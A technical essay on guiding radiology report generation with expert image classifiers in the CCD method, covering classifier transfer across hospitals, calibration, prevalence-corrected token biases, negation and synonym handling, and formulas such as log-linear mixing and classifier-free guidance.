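CCD seems to work about equally well with MedSigLIP or the DenseNet as its expert. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it benefits from a stronger expert, but their evidence is weak. They compared the finished reports but not the accuracy of the two classifiers, so it isn't clear that MedSigLIP was stronger on these images. Switching to MedSigLIP raised RadGraph-F1 by 0.31 points, and removing nine labels from the DenseNet raised it by almost as much. The reports' score for describing change over time fell from 17.58 to 16.80 with MedSigLIP.

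Unlike a DenseNet, experts of this kind give scores that depend on how the descriptions are worded. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) measured how well MedSigLIP detects tuberculosis with five sets of phrases. On one collection of X-rays, the AUC ranged from 0.738 to 0.800. Anyone using such a model should settle on the wording before the final test, or they may choose phrases that happen to suit the test images.

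### Images from another hospital

With the best-known wording unchanged, MedSigLIP's AUC for tuberculosis was 0.976 on one collection, 0.907 on another and 0.800 on a third. Some collections are harder than others, so not all of the difference comes from changing hospitals. Still, the spread shows that a user can learn little about performance at a new site from a single test result.

Fytas and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they tested several DenseNets from TorchXRayVision, the library CCD uses, on the Cambridge images. They then trained each network further on about 13,000 X-rays from the same hospital. The AUCs below, measured against the radiologists' image labels, are from before and after that training.

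| Original training data | Atelectasis | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0.78 → 0.85 |
| MIMIC-CXR, labels from the CheXpert labeler | 0.57 → 0.69 | 0.66 → 0.82 |
| MIMIC-CXR, labels from the NegBio labeler | 0.58 → 0.68 | 0.81 → 0.83 |
| Six datasets combined | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.88 → 0.85 |

Local training helped most where the original network did badly, and it did not help the combined network on consolidation. The networks in the two MIMIC-CXR rows have the same design and learned from the same images, but different software extracted their labels from the reports, and their AUCs for consolidation differed by 0.15. A user can therefore learn fairly little from a classifier's name and architecture, and needs to test the exact version.

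This is why the uncertainty over which data CCD's DenseNet classifier was trained on matters. If it was trained on MIMIC-CXR, the main results would overstate how well CCD works at other hospitals, even if no test image appeared in the training data. If it was trained on CheXpert, as the released code suggests, the main test already uses images from a different hospital, which makes the gain more impressive.

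Using the combined DenseNet would undermine CCD's existing tests, although it looks like the best choice from the table. Its training data include CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and OpenI (another name for IU-Xray), so none of the three would test it on images from a new source. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own experiment, where the classifier's training data also included OpenI.

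Lotfinia and colleagues audited a simple classifier trained on CheXpert. They replaced X-rays with others that had the opposite label, which should reverse a correct answer. The classifier reversed 68.6% of its correct answers on CheXpert but only 59.5% on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a second hospital. Qwen3-VL-32B, which did not have the classifier's advantage of training on CheXpert, reversed 49.6% and 48.4%. The classifier's lead fell from 19 percentage points on CheXpert to 11 on MIMIC-CXR.

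### Whether the two models make the same mistakes

Two equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in how much they could help. Suppose the base model is right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no judgments and the expert is right on 850. The table gives two hypothetical ways their errors could overlap.

| | Mostly shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 790 | 680 |
| Only the expert right | 60 | 170 |
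| Only the base model right | 10 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 140 | 30 |

Always following the expert gives 850 correct judgments in both cases, but a perfect combination of the two models could give 860 with shared errors and 970 with independent ones. Guidance combines the models imperfectly, but it can get some of this benefit if each model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. For this reason, even an expert that is slightly less accurate than the base model may be useful. When the errors are independent, however, a high guidance weight risks losing the 120 cases that only the base model gets right.

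The results of the first comparison are enough to fill in this table for each finding. Some causes of shared errors can be identified in advance. MAIRA-2 uses a version of the RAD-DINO vision encoder, so a classifier built on RAD-DINO features could miss the same details. LLaVA-Rad was trained only on MIMIC-CXR reports, and a classifier trained on labels from those reports would learn the same omissions.

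Even unrelated models can do worse on the same patients. In the opposite-label test, the simple classifier reversed 72.2% of its correct answers for patients under 50 and 53.1% for those aged 70 or over. For Gemma-4-26B, the rates were 61.2% and 48.3%. Lotfinia and colleagues did not adjust for the mix of findings in each age group, so age may not be the cause. Still, a classifier that is weakest on the same patients as the base model will help least where the text most needs correcting.

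### When the expert is confidently wrong

If CCD's classifier gives an absent finding a score of 0.95, the finding enters the anchor prompt in the same form as a correct detection. The odds of the finding's tokens also rise by a factor of 3.16. Under greedy decoding, the model then chooses the false word if its probability after mixing was already at least about a third of the leading word's. The score stays the same for the whole report, so the word's odds are raised again at every later position where it could fit. Once the word appears, the base model continues from it and may add a size, a side or a likely cause that didn't come from the classifier.

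If the classifier wrongly scores a finding near zero, the finding stays out of the anchor prompt and its tokens become less likely. This error is harder to notice because the report omits the finding but otherwise reads normally.

High confidence offers little protection against wrong answers. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, each system's average confidence in its wrong answers was between 80.7% and 98.0%. They also showed each system a photograph of a cat in place of every X-ray. Gemma-4-26B mostly declined to answer, but the simple classifier could not decline and answered "yes" to 84% of the questions. An expert classifier therefore needs a separate check that the input is the kind of image it was built for.

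Random errors usually do less damage than systematic ones. If wrong scores are scattered across images and findings, many of them favor a word that has a very low probability under the base model, and tripling its odds rarely changes the text. Upward and downward errors also partly cancel out on average. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that reports guided by random scores were about as good as unguided ones.

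A classifier's systematic errors push the same word in the same direction on similar images. Suppose a classifier regularly mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung. The base model may also find a collapsed lung plausible on those images, so the right and wrong words are close in probability and the classifier's push determines which one the model writes. Averages over a whole test set can hide this if the affected group is small. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* cites evidence that chest X-ray classifiers miss findings more often in some patient groups, and warns that a model given a classifier's scores may follow a score that is clinically wrong.

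The simplest remedy is to switch off the labels that fail these checks. In CCD, fixing a label's score at 0.5 keeps that label out of the anchor prompt and sets its bias to zero, while the other labels work as before. Another option is to use different classifiers for different findings or images. *Picking the Right Specialist* (2026) assembled 17 chest X-ray classifiers with varied designs and training data so that software could select among them. Either approach needs labeled images from the place where the system will run, with enough from each important patient group to reveal a consistent error.

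## Turning classifier scores into changes to particular words

An image classifier gives each finding one score for the whole image. The score doesn't indicate which token should become more likely, or when. If effusion scores 0.9, the word "effusion" fits after "There is a small left", makes no sense after "The heart size is", and would be an error after "There is no".

There are four main ways to get from a score to a word:

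| Method | What it changes | Does the change depend on the text so far? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor prompt | The base model's input | Yes, through the base model | A second prediction for each token |
| Fixed token bias | The logits of a label's tokens | No | A list of tokens for each label |
| Partial-text classifier | The logits of all candidate tokens | Yes | A classifier trained on unfinished text |
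| Image-text scoring | The choice between candidate sentences | Yes | Several candidates at each step |

CCD uses an anchor prompt and a fixed bias. The anchor prompt leaves the wording to the base model, which can write "cardiomegaly" or "the heart is enlarged" wherever the sentence allows it, but nobody can calculate in advance how far the prompt will shift a probability. The bias has a known size, but it is the same at every position.

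### Classifiers that work on unfinished text

*FUDGE* (2021) handles timing with a classifier whose input is the text so far plus one candidate token. The classifier estimates the probability that the finished text will have some desired attribute. If y is the text so far, v the candidate token and a the attribute, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(v \mid y, a) = \frac{P(v \mid y)\,P(a \mid y, v)}{P(a \mid y)}$$

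The base model supplies P(v | y) and the classifier supplies P(a | y, v). The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the software can leave it out and rescale the results to add up to one. In practice, the software adds log P(a | y, v) to each candidate's logit.

Suppose the attribute is "the finished report mentions an effusion". To use invented numbers, the classifier might give 0.98 near the start of the report if the next word is "effusion" and 0.90 if it is something else, because the report can still mention the effusion later. The ratio is only 1.09, so the guidance barely matters. In the last sentence, "effusion" might still score 0.98 while another word scores 0.20, which raises the ratio to 4.9. Once the report has mentioned the effusion, every candidate scores close to 1 and the guidance has almost no effect, whereas a fixed bias would keep promoting the word.

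One can train such a classifier on finished texts with known labels by giving every unfinished version of a text the label of the whole text. For X-ray reports, an automatic labeler such as CheXbert could supply the labels. But the classifier's input doesn't include the image, so an image classifier still has to determine which findings the report should mention. The text classifier also has to score many candidate tokens at every step, so software normally limits it to the most probable ones.

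In *CtrlDiff*, Huang and Tang (2025) add a guidance weight w to the same rule by raising the classifier's probability to the power w. At w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and larger weights increase the classifier's influence. Their model fills in blocks of several tokens in parallel, so an exact calculation would have to classify every possible block, which is about 10¹⁸ combinations for a block of four tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000. They instead substitute one token at a time and treat the positions as independent. This approximation could cause errors in medical findings, because "no" and "effusion" may fall in the same block and their meaning depends on the combination.

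### Scoring whole sentences against the image

CLIP-guided decoding ranks candidate continuations, usually complete sentences, instead of adjusting individual tokens. The base model writes several candidates, and an image-text model scores how well each one matches the picture. The software combines that score with the base model's probability for the candidate, keeps the best ones and repeats the process.

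This avoids most of the trouble with vocabulary. "The heart is enlarged" and "there is cardiomegaly" can both score well without anyone listing them as synonyms. But the image-text model can only choose among the sentences the base model generates, and if all of them omit the effusion, no weight can add it. Such an omission is more likely with ordinary beam search because its candidates often resemble each other. Wang and colleagues describe a variant, Diverse Beam Search, that divides the candidates into groups and favors differences between the groups.

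The match score isn't a probability, so its weight has no natural value. The image-text model also has to distinguish "effusion" from "no effusion". MedSigLIP, the alternative expert in CCD, depends on this ability because Zhang and colleagues give it two phrases for each finding that differ only by the word "no". CCD worked about as well with MedSigLIP as with the DenseNet, so MedSigLIP probably handles this simple negation at least some of the time. This result provides little evidence about longer sentences in which some findings are present and others absent.

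### Calibration

CCD uses log-odds to convert each score into a bias, so the scores should be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the images that score 0.3 for a finding should have it. A high AUC does not guarantee this, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave the AUC unchanged but lower every log-odds value by at least 2.3, which is enough to cut a word's odds to a tenth at w = 1.

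The usual remedy is to fit a curve from the classifier's output to the observed frequency of the finding, using labeled images that the classifier did not train on. A logistic curve has only two parameters per finding, so it can work with fairly few images, although rare findings still need enough positive cases. The images should come from the hospital where the system will run, since a curve fitted at one hospital may be wrong at another.

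### Posterior odds and likelihood ratios

Rare findings remain a problem even with perfect calibration. Suppose 3% of patients have a finding and the classifier gives one image a score of 0.30. The log-odds of 0.30 are −0.85, so a bias based on the score alone makes the finding's name less likely to be generated, even though the score is ten times the base rate.

The score gives the posterior odds, which combine the evidence in the image with how common the finding is. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence alone, by comparing how probable the image is if the finding is present with how probable it is if the finding is absent. Bayes' rule connects them:

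$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here s is the calibrated score and π is the prevalence, the share of images with the finding. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the corrected bias:

$$b = \log\frac{s}{1-s} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

In the example, b is −0.85 − (−3.48) = 2.63, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 14. At CCD's default settings, the uncorrected bias would multiply the word's odds by 0.65. The corrected bias would reach the cap and multiply them by 3.16.

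The correction makes sense when the base model already supplies the prior, meaning how common the finding is before anyone looks at this image. A model trained on X-ray reports normally does, because its next-word probabilities reflect how often those reports mention effusions. Adding the classifier's uncorrected log-odds would then count the rarity of the finding twice.

The uncorrected log-odds are right when the classifier's judgment replaces the base model's instead of adding to it. For example, software could answer a yes-or-no question by setting the odds of "yes" to s/(1−s). This may be the better choice when the base model's prior is useless, such as when it answers "yes" to everything.

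If the finding is more or less common at the new hospital than in the reports the base model learned from, the prior needs adjusting. The software can do this by adding the log-odds of the local prevalence and subtracting the log-odds of the prevalence in those reports.

In the corrected formula, π is the prevalence in the images used to calibrate the classifier, which can be hard to determine. In the CheXpert data as *TorchXRayVision* loads it, 29,718 images have a positive label for atelectasis, 17,621 have a negative one, and the rest of the 191,010 have no usable label. The prevalence is 63% among the labeled images but 16% if missing labels count as negative. Choosing the wrong one changes the likelihood ratio by a factor of nine. Fitting a new calibration curve on fully labeled local images avoids the problem, because π is then the share of positives in that set.

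Even the corrected formula can overstate the evidence, because the base model has also processed the image. Adding the full likelihood ratio assumes that the two models' errors are independent given the true state of the finding. If both models rely on the same faint shadow, the software counts it twice. If the classifier adds no information to what the base model already has, the correct bias is zero. The risk of double counting is a good reason to keep w below 1.

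### What TorchXRayVision's rescaling does

To move each finding's threshold t to 0.5, the library behind CCD's default expert transforms the raw output x with two straight lines:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x}{2t} & \text{if } x \le t \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{1-x}{2(1-t)} & \text{if } x > t \end{cases}$$

The threshold t maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on held-out images from the training dataset. In the library's DenseNet trained on several datasets, t is about 0.20 for lung opacity, 0.10 for effusion and 0.01 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A raw output of 0.01 for pneumothorax therefore becomes about 0.5.

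The result isn't a calibrated probability in the usual sense, although the library's developers call it "a nice calibrated probability output". If the raw output is a well-calibrated probability, the difference between the two rates is largest where that output is equally common among images with and without the finding. An output at that point isn't evidence for or against the finding, so the probability of the finding equals its prevalence. A rescaled score of 0.5 then means that the finding is about as likely as in the average patient, rather than that it has a 50% chance of being present.

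The rescaling is therefore a rough version of the prevalence correction. The table compares the two for a calibrated classifier and a finding with 10% prevalence, so t is also 0.10.

| Raw output | Raw odds | Rescaled score | Odds of the rescaled score | True likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
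| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 11.0 |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.94 | 17.0 | 81.0 |

The prevalence correction raises the log-odds by 2.2 in every row. The rescaling raises them by that much only at the threshold and by less everywhere else, so it understates the evidence for a finding and overstates the evidence against it. It still moves the scores in the right direction. In the earlier example, with a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.03, the rescaled score is 0.64, so CCD would promote the word, but only weakly.

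Subtracting the prevalence from the library's default scores is therefore a mistake. In that example, it would give a likelihood ratio of 57 instead of 14. The subtraction should come after a proper calibration, which can start from either the raw or the rescaled output.

The rescaling causes a different problem for the anchor prompt, which lists every finding that scores above 0.5. The prompt should list only findings that are probably present, but a rescaled score just over 0.5 may mean a finding is only slightly more likely than average. Suppose 3% of 1,000 patients have a finding, and the threshold catches 85% of them with a false positive rate of 15%. The anchor prompt would then list the finding correctly for about 26 patients and wrongly for about 146.

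A user of the library, danielemolino, reported a similar pattern with the models trained on several datasets in *High number of false positives on MIMIC-CXR-JPG (threshold 0.5)*. At a cutoff of 0.5, the models flagged 1,288 effusions where the labels had 354, and 1,385 cases of cardiomegaly where the labels had 290. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's test and the labels look odd. They include more cases of consolidation than effusion, although effusion is five times as common as consolidation in the library's overall totals. Still, it is worth counting how often each finding would enter the anchor prompt before generating any guided reports.

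A sensible design lists findings in the anchor prompt when their calibrated probability is high, and uses the likelihood ratio to set the token bias. A finding with a probability of 0.30 and a prevalence of 0.03 would stay out of the prompt, but its words would become more likely.

### Labels that span several tokens

A tokenizer may split "atelectasis" into pieces such as "at", "elect" and "asis". If software adds the bias to all three regardless of context, it also promotes the ordinary word "at" throughout the report. Biasing both words of "pleural effusion" also promotes "pleural thickening".

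One simple solution is to allow only single-token words, though this would exclude many medical terms. NVIDIA's *Control generated text using logits processor*, a code example for its text-generation software, limits how many tokens the chosen word may have. The code also checks whether the tokenizer adds a start marker or a leading space, since a word often has a different token ID at the start of a line than after a space.

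Another option is to track how much of the label the model has already written. micm-nlp, a small language-processing library, includes a tool that does this for a closed list of allowed phrases. At each step, it keeps the phrases that match the text so far and blocks every token that wouldn't continue one of them. Guidance needs a version that adds a bias to the next token of a matching label and leaves other tokens available.

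The first piece is the hard part, because the software has to bias it before knowing whether the label will follow. Suppose the guidance should make the complete label three times as likely relative to other text. If q is the probability that the base model will complete the label after its first piece, the correct multiplier for that piece is

$$3q + (1-q)$$

If "pleural" leads to "effusion" 70% of the time (q = 0.7), its multiplier is 2.4, compared with 1.04 for "at" if it leads to "atelectasis" 2% of the time. The bias on the later pieces supplies the rest of the increase. Calculating q exactly requires looking ahead, but a rough estimate from a collection of reports would prevent the worst mistakes.

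Under greedy decoding or sampling, biasing every piece of a long name usually does little extra harm, since the later pieces are nearly certain once the first has appeared. Beam search is riskier because the software may add each bias to a candidate's running total. A label with four pieces then gets the bonus four times, which turns a multiplier of 3 into 81.

### Synonyms

Radiologists may describe the same finding as "cardiomegaly", "enlarged cardiac silhouette" or "the heart is enlarged", so a bias on the label's own name can change the wording without changing the claim.

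Suppose a healthy patient's report begins "There is mild", and the base model gives "cardiomegaly" a probability of 0.40 and "enlargement" 0.30, with the rest spread over many other words. With CCD's default settings, a classifier score of 0.05 reduces the odds of "cardiomegaly" to about a third of their original value. Its probability falls to 0.17, but the probability of "enlargement" rises to 0.41. Greedy decoding would now write "There is mild enlargement of the heart", which is the same error in different words. The combined probability of the two words falls only from 0.70 to 0.59.

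Conversely, a high score may lead the model to replace a correct "enlarged heart" with "cardiomegaly". This adds no information, but it can change ROUGE-L and other lexical metrics. In their documentation, Zhang and colleagues describe a higher β as a "stronger push toward clinical terminology", which describes this effect fairly.

A list of synonyms helps, but many of the words are ambiguous. "Enlarged" can describe a lymph node, and "fluid" can refer to edema or an effusion. Words that could describe several findings should get a smaller bias or none. The anchor prompt has less of this problem, because the base model can connect "cardiomegaly" in the prompt with a different phrase in the report.

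### Negation

Chest X-ray reports contain many statements such as "no pleural effusion", and a fixed bias on "effusion" affects these the same way it affects positive statements. If the classifier scores effusion at 0.9 and the report so far reads "There is no pleural", CCD's bias triples the odds of "effusion", making the model more likely to write that there is no effusion when the classifier has detected one. With a score of 0.05, the bias discourages the correct statement "no pleural effusion", and the report may leave it out. CheXbert-F1 may not reflect this omission if the scoring treats an unmentioned finding as absent.

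The base model's output often determines whether a finding is present or absent before the label's name appears, when the model generates "a" or "no" after "There is". Neither word is part of a label's name, so a bias on the name cannot affect that choice. An anchor prompt can, because it changes the probabilities of all tokens. This may be partly why most of CCD's gain in RadGraph-F1 appears to come from the anchor prompt.

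Bayes' rule gives the right multiplier for each kind of statement, provided the score is calibrated. Text that asserts the finding should get s/π, text that denies it should get (1−s)/(1−π), and text that has nothing to do with it should get 1. For a finding with a prevalence of 3%:

| Calibrated score | Text that asserts the finding | Text that denies it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 0.72 |
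| 0.03 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 1.02 |

Dividing the first multiplier by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is 14 for a score of 0.30. The corrected bias is therefore exact for a direct choice between asserting and denying a finding, but somewhat too strong when the alternative is an unrelated word. In the last row, the very low score gives almost no reason to encourage a denial, because the finding was already unlikely. The useful change there is to discourage a false assertion.

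Applying these multipliers requires software to determine what a sentence claims before the sentence is finished. A simple rule is to use the denial multiplier after words such as "no" or "without" until the clause ends. The rule fails on "no change in the effusion", which asserts the finding. It also fails on "the effusion has resolved", where the denial comes after the biased word. A partial-text classifier could handle both by estimating r, the probability that the finished report will assert the finding if a given token comes next. The multiplier for that token is then

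$$r\,\frac{s}{\pi} + (1-r)\,\frac{1-s}{1-\pi}$$

Unlike a bias on the label's name, this method can change the probabilities of "a" and "no". An alternative that needs less compute is to let the base model finish several candidate sentences, extract their labels with CheXbert and compare those labels with the specialist classifier's scores. Both approaches are affected by the text classifier's mistakes about negation.

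### What is known about CCD's own mapping

How CCD maps labels to tokens is unclear. Zhang and colleagues write in the paper only that the bias for a selected label is "uniformly added to the token logits". They don't explain there or in the documentation what happens when a label spans several tokens, has synonyms or follows "no". It is also unclear whether only findings that score above 0.5 are "selected". If so, the bias could never be negative, but Zhang and colleagues describe it on their project page as penalizing unsupported findings, so low-scoring findings are probably selected too.

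Zhang and colleagues describe scores for 14 CheXpert labels, but *TorchXRayVision* lists only 12 for that dataset, omitting "No Finding" and "Support Devices". The library also uses "Effusion" where CheXpert uses "Pleural Effusion". If the software builds its token list from the longer name, it may also bias "pleural". If it includes "No Finding" and biases each word separately, it would bias "no" everywhere in the report.

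Anyone who runs CCD can settle this by printing the tokens it changes. They can also compare the logits with β at 0 and at 0.5 after a few fixed openings, such as "There is a", "There is no pleural" and "No change in the", using the same image and anchor prompt each time. If "effusion" gets the same boost after all three, the bias ignores negation.

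## Formulas for combining the two models

CCD averages log-probabilities from two prompts, but other methods use different rules, and the same guidance weight can have different effects in each. Averaging, log-linear mixing and extrapolation all need two complete sets of next-token probabilities. A classifier with 14 scores can't supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so its findings usually enter through an anchor prompt. Multiplication instead uses a separate score directly.

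In the formulas below, $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ with the normal prompt and $q_i$ is its probability with the anchor prompt. The example is again the report that begins "There is a left-sided". Without the labels, the probabilities are 0.20 for "effusion", 0.50 for "opacity" and 0.30 for another word, and with the labels they are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20.

### Averaging the probabilities

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

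$$(1-w)\,p_i + w\,q_i$$

At w = 0 the labels have no effect, and at w = 1 only the anchored prediction counts. At w = 0.5 the three words get probabilities of 0.325, 0.425 and 0.25.

With averaging, a token can remain likely even if one prompt gives it zero probability. If the base model gives a hallucinated word a probability of 0.90 and the labels reduce it to zero, the average at w = 0.5 is still 0.45. Averaging is therefore a poor way to remove errors, though it does preserve correct words that only one prompt supports.

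*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) averages the probabilities of two text-only models at steps where the base model is unsure, then takes the most probable token. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging two models' probabilities for complete texts and sampling one text gives an expected accuracy equal to the weighted average of the models' accuracies. The expected accuracy therefore can't exceed that of the better model.

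This limit doesn't apply to greedy decoding. Suppose both predictions give the right word a probability of 0.40, but each gives 0.60 to a different wrong word. Greedy decoding from either prediction would choose a wrong word. Their average gives the right word 0.40 and each wrong word 0.30, so greedy decoding from the average would choose the right word.

### Log-linear mixing

CCD's prompt-mixing step uses log-linear mixing, with α as the weight. In terms of probabilities, the rule is

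$$\frac{p_i^{\,1-w}\,q_i^{\,w}}{Z}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

Z is the sum of the numerators over the vocabulary. The endpoints of w mean the same as they do with averaging. In the example, w = 0.5 gives almost the same result as the ordinary average because the two predictions are fairly similar.

The rules differ most when the predictions disagree. With log-linear mixing, a token that has zero probability under either prompt also has zero probability in the mixture, for every w strictly between 0 and 1. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect.

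Chan and colleagues found that rules that require agreement between two models beat averaging on tasks such as writing database queries and solving arithmetic problems. They combined pairs of text models with 7 to 14 billion parameters each, or used one such model with two prompts. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each text worked best overall. This is decent evidence that requiring agreement helps, but they did not test images or specialist classifiers, and they saw no such gain on a multiple-choice test.

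MARINE, which puts an object detector's labels into a second prompt, also uses log-linear mixing. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Classifier-Free Guidance*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe a weight that ranges from 0, which gives the original output, to 1, which gives output based entirely on the labeled prompt. Despite the paper's title, weights in this range only interpolate between the two predictions, whereas classifier-free guidance usually goes beyond the prediction from the labeled prompt.

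### Extrapolation and classifier-free guidance

The log-linear formula also works with w above 1. Written with logarithms, and leaving out the rescaling, the score is

$$\log p_i + w\,(\log q_i - \log p_i)$$

The term in brackets is how much the labels changed the token's log-probability. At w = 1, the formula applies this change once, which gives the anchored prediction. At w = 2, it applies the change twice, so a token that the labels made more likely becomes even more likely.

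| Rule | "effusion" | "opacity" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels (w = 0) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average, w = 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.425 | 0.25 |
| Log-linear mixing, w = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| With labels (w = 1) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Extrapolation, w = 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Extrapolation, w = 2 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

An ordinary average can't safely be extended this way because it can produce negative probabilities. At w = 4, the third word's probability would be 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10.

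In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) adapted extrapolation from image generation to text models by comparing predictions with and without the user's prompt. At w = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, but its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that the technique also helps models follow system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot.

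Sanchez and colleagues also had the formula move away from the prediction for a "negative prompt", which describes what the text should avoid, instead of the prediction for the normal prompt. The negative prompt could list the findings that an expert classifier predicts are probably absent.

Extrapolation amplifies every difference between the two predictions, including those that have nothing to do with the findings. If the anchor prompt makes the model write in shorter sentences, w = 2 exaggerates that too. A fixed bias on the label's tokens doesn't have this problem.

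Some papers write the formula as (1 + w) log q − w log p. Their w = 1 corresponds to w = 2 here, so anyone copying a recommended weight needs to know which convention it uses.

### Multiplying by a separate score

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, used a language model to write commands for robots. The language model received the instruction but no information about the scene. A separate "grounding function" scored how well each unfinished command suited the scene, and the software multiplied the two numbers. With a guidance weight added, the rule is

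$$\frac{p_i\,g_i^{\,w}}{Z}$$

Here $g_i$ is the score of the text so far with token $i$ added. At $w = 0$, the text comes from the base model alone. Huang and colleagues used no weight, which corresponds to $w = 1$. The base model's probabilities still count in full at that setting, so the expert does not determine the text alone.

The score has to work on unfinished text, as the classifier's score does in FUDGE. If the robot can pick up at least one object, "pick" and "pick up" should both get high scores, and scores for different objects should differ only once the text names the object.

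A score of zero from either source removes a token. For commands involving hazards such as knives, Huang and colleagues used a tiny positive score instead of zero, because otherwise the whole product could become zero. For a user's preferences, they scored preferred objects 0.5 and other objects 0.1, which multiplied the odds of a preferred object relative to the others by five.

With greedy decoding, grounding raised the success rate from 11% to 79% on box-packing tasks and from 20% to 43% on letter-arranging tasks. A multimodal base model would probably gain less, since it already takes the image as input.

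The derivation of the rule relies on assumptions that don't fit X-ray reports well. For text y, scene s and instruction ℓ, Huang and colleagues first obtain

$$P(y \mid s,\ell) \propto \frac{P(y \mid \ell)\,P(y \mid s)}{P(y)}$$

The derivation then drops P(y) by assuming that all texts are equally likely beforehand. In radiology, "no pleural effusion" is far more common than "large right effusion", so dropping P(y) counts that difference twice. Subtracting the log-odds of prevalence from a classifier's score corrects the same error. The derivation also assumes that scene and instruction are independent given the text, which is more plausible for a robot's language model than for a base model and a classifier that look at the same X-ray.

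The four rules compare as follows:

| Rule | w = 0 | w = 1 | Base model considers the token impossible | Anchored prediction or score is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Base model alone | Anchored prediction alone | Token can survive | Token can survive if w < 1 |
| Log-linear mixing | Base model alone | Anchored prediction alone | Removed | Removed |
| Extrapolation (w > 1) | Outside the range | Anchored prediction alone, where the range begins | Score is undefined, and enormous if $p_i$ is merely tiny | Removed |
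| Multiplication | Base model alone | Base model times score | Removed | Removed |

(The "removed" entries for log-linear mixing assume that w is strictly between 0 and 1, and the last one for multiplication assumes that w is above 0.)

### Why extrapolation needs a plausibility constraint

Extrapolation divides by a power of $p_i$, so it can give a high score to a nonsensical token. Suppose a stray fragment of computer code has a probability of one in a million without the labels and one in a thousand with them. At w = 2, its score before rescaling is 0.001² / 0.000001 = 1.0, and the score of "effusion" is 0.45² / 0.20 = 1.01. After rescaling, each has a probability of about 42%, although neither prompt made the code fragment likely.

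*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a more extreme form of this problem. Its method scores each token by a large language model's log-probability minus a small one's. Under greedy decoding, extrapolation approaches this method as w grows without limit. In one sentence about Barack Obama's birth, the token "NetMessage" got the highest score because its probability was 3 × 10⁻⁹ in the large model and only 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the small one.

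Their solution was a plausibility constraint. Applied to the anchored prediction, it keeps token i only if

$$q_i \ge c \cdot \max_j q_j$$

Li and colleagues set the cutoff c to 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the most likely token's probability. In the example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.45, so the threshold is 0.045, which removes the code fragment. The threshold rises with the model's confidence. When one token has a probability of 0.99, no other token can reach the threshold of 0.099, so guidance can't change an obvious word.

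The result depends on which prediction the constraint tests. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.06 with the labels (q) and 0.0001 without them (p). The word passes the test on q, and extrapolation at w = 2 then raises its probability to about 96%. Testing p instead would remove the word, because the threshold there is 0.05. But it would also remove a correct finding to which the base model gave a probability of 0.03, and the classifier could help most with such findings. A reasonable compromise is to test p with a much smaller cutoff, such as c = 0.01.

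Log-linear mixing needs the constraint less because a token's score before rescaling can't exceed the larger of its two probabilities. CCD's bias cap also limits the damage. Since the constraint can improve text even without guidance, a fair comparison applies it to the unguided model too.

### When greedy decoding changes its choice

Let A be the token that greedy decoding would choose without guidance, and B a competitor. For log-linear mixing, extrapolation and multiplication, the guided score has the form log p + wb. The adjustment b is log q − log p for the first two rules and log g for multiplication. In CCD's token-bias step, b is the capped log-odds and β plays the part of w. B overtakes A when

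$$\log p_B + w\,b_B > \log p_A + w\,b_A$$

which rearranges to

$$w\,(b_B - b_A) > \log p_A - \log p_B$$

In words, the weight times the difference in bias must exceed the gap in log-probability.

In the running example, the log-probability gap between "opacity" and "effusion" is log(0.50/0.20) = 0.92. The labels raise the log-probability of "effusion" by 0.81 and lower that of "opacity" by 0.36, a difference of 1.17. The model therefore writes "opacity" at every weight below w = 0.92/1.17, or about 0.785, and "effusion" above it, which can change the rest of the sentence too. Ordinary averaging switches at 0.75, under a similar condition that uses probabilities instead of logarithms.

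A guided report stays word for word the same until w reaches the lowest switching point at any position. This point can be calculated without trying different weights:

1. Run the base model without guidance and save the probabilities at each step.
2. Run the finished text through the model once more with the anchor prompt, to get q at every step.
3. At each step, calculate the switching weight for every competitor with a larger b than the chosen token.
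4. Take the smallest of these weights.

The calculation gives only the first change, because later tokens then follow different text. At a fixed position, raising w can only move the choice to a token with a larger b. This does not hold for whole reports, where a finding can disappear at one weight and return at a higher one because an earlier word changed.

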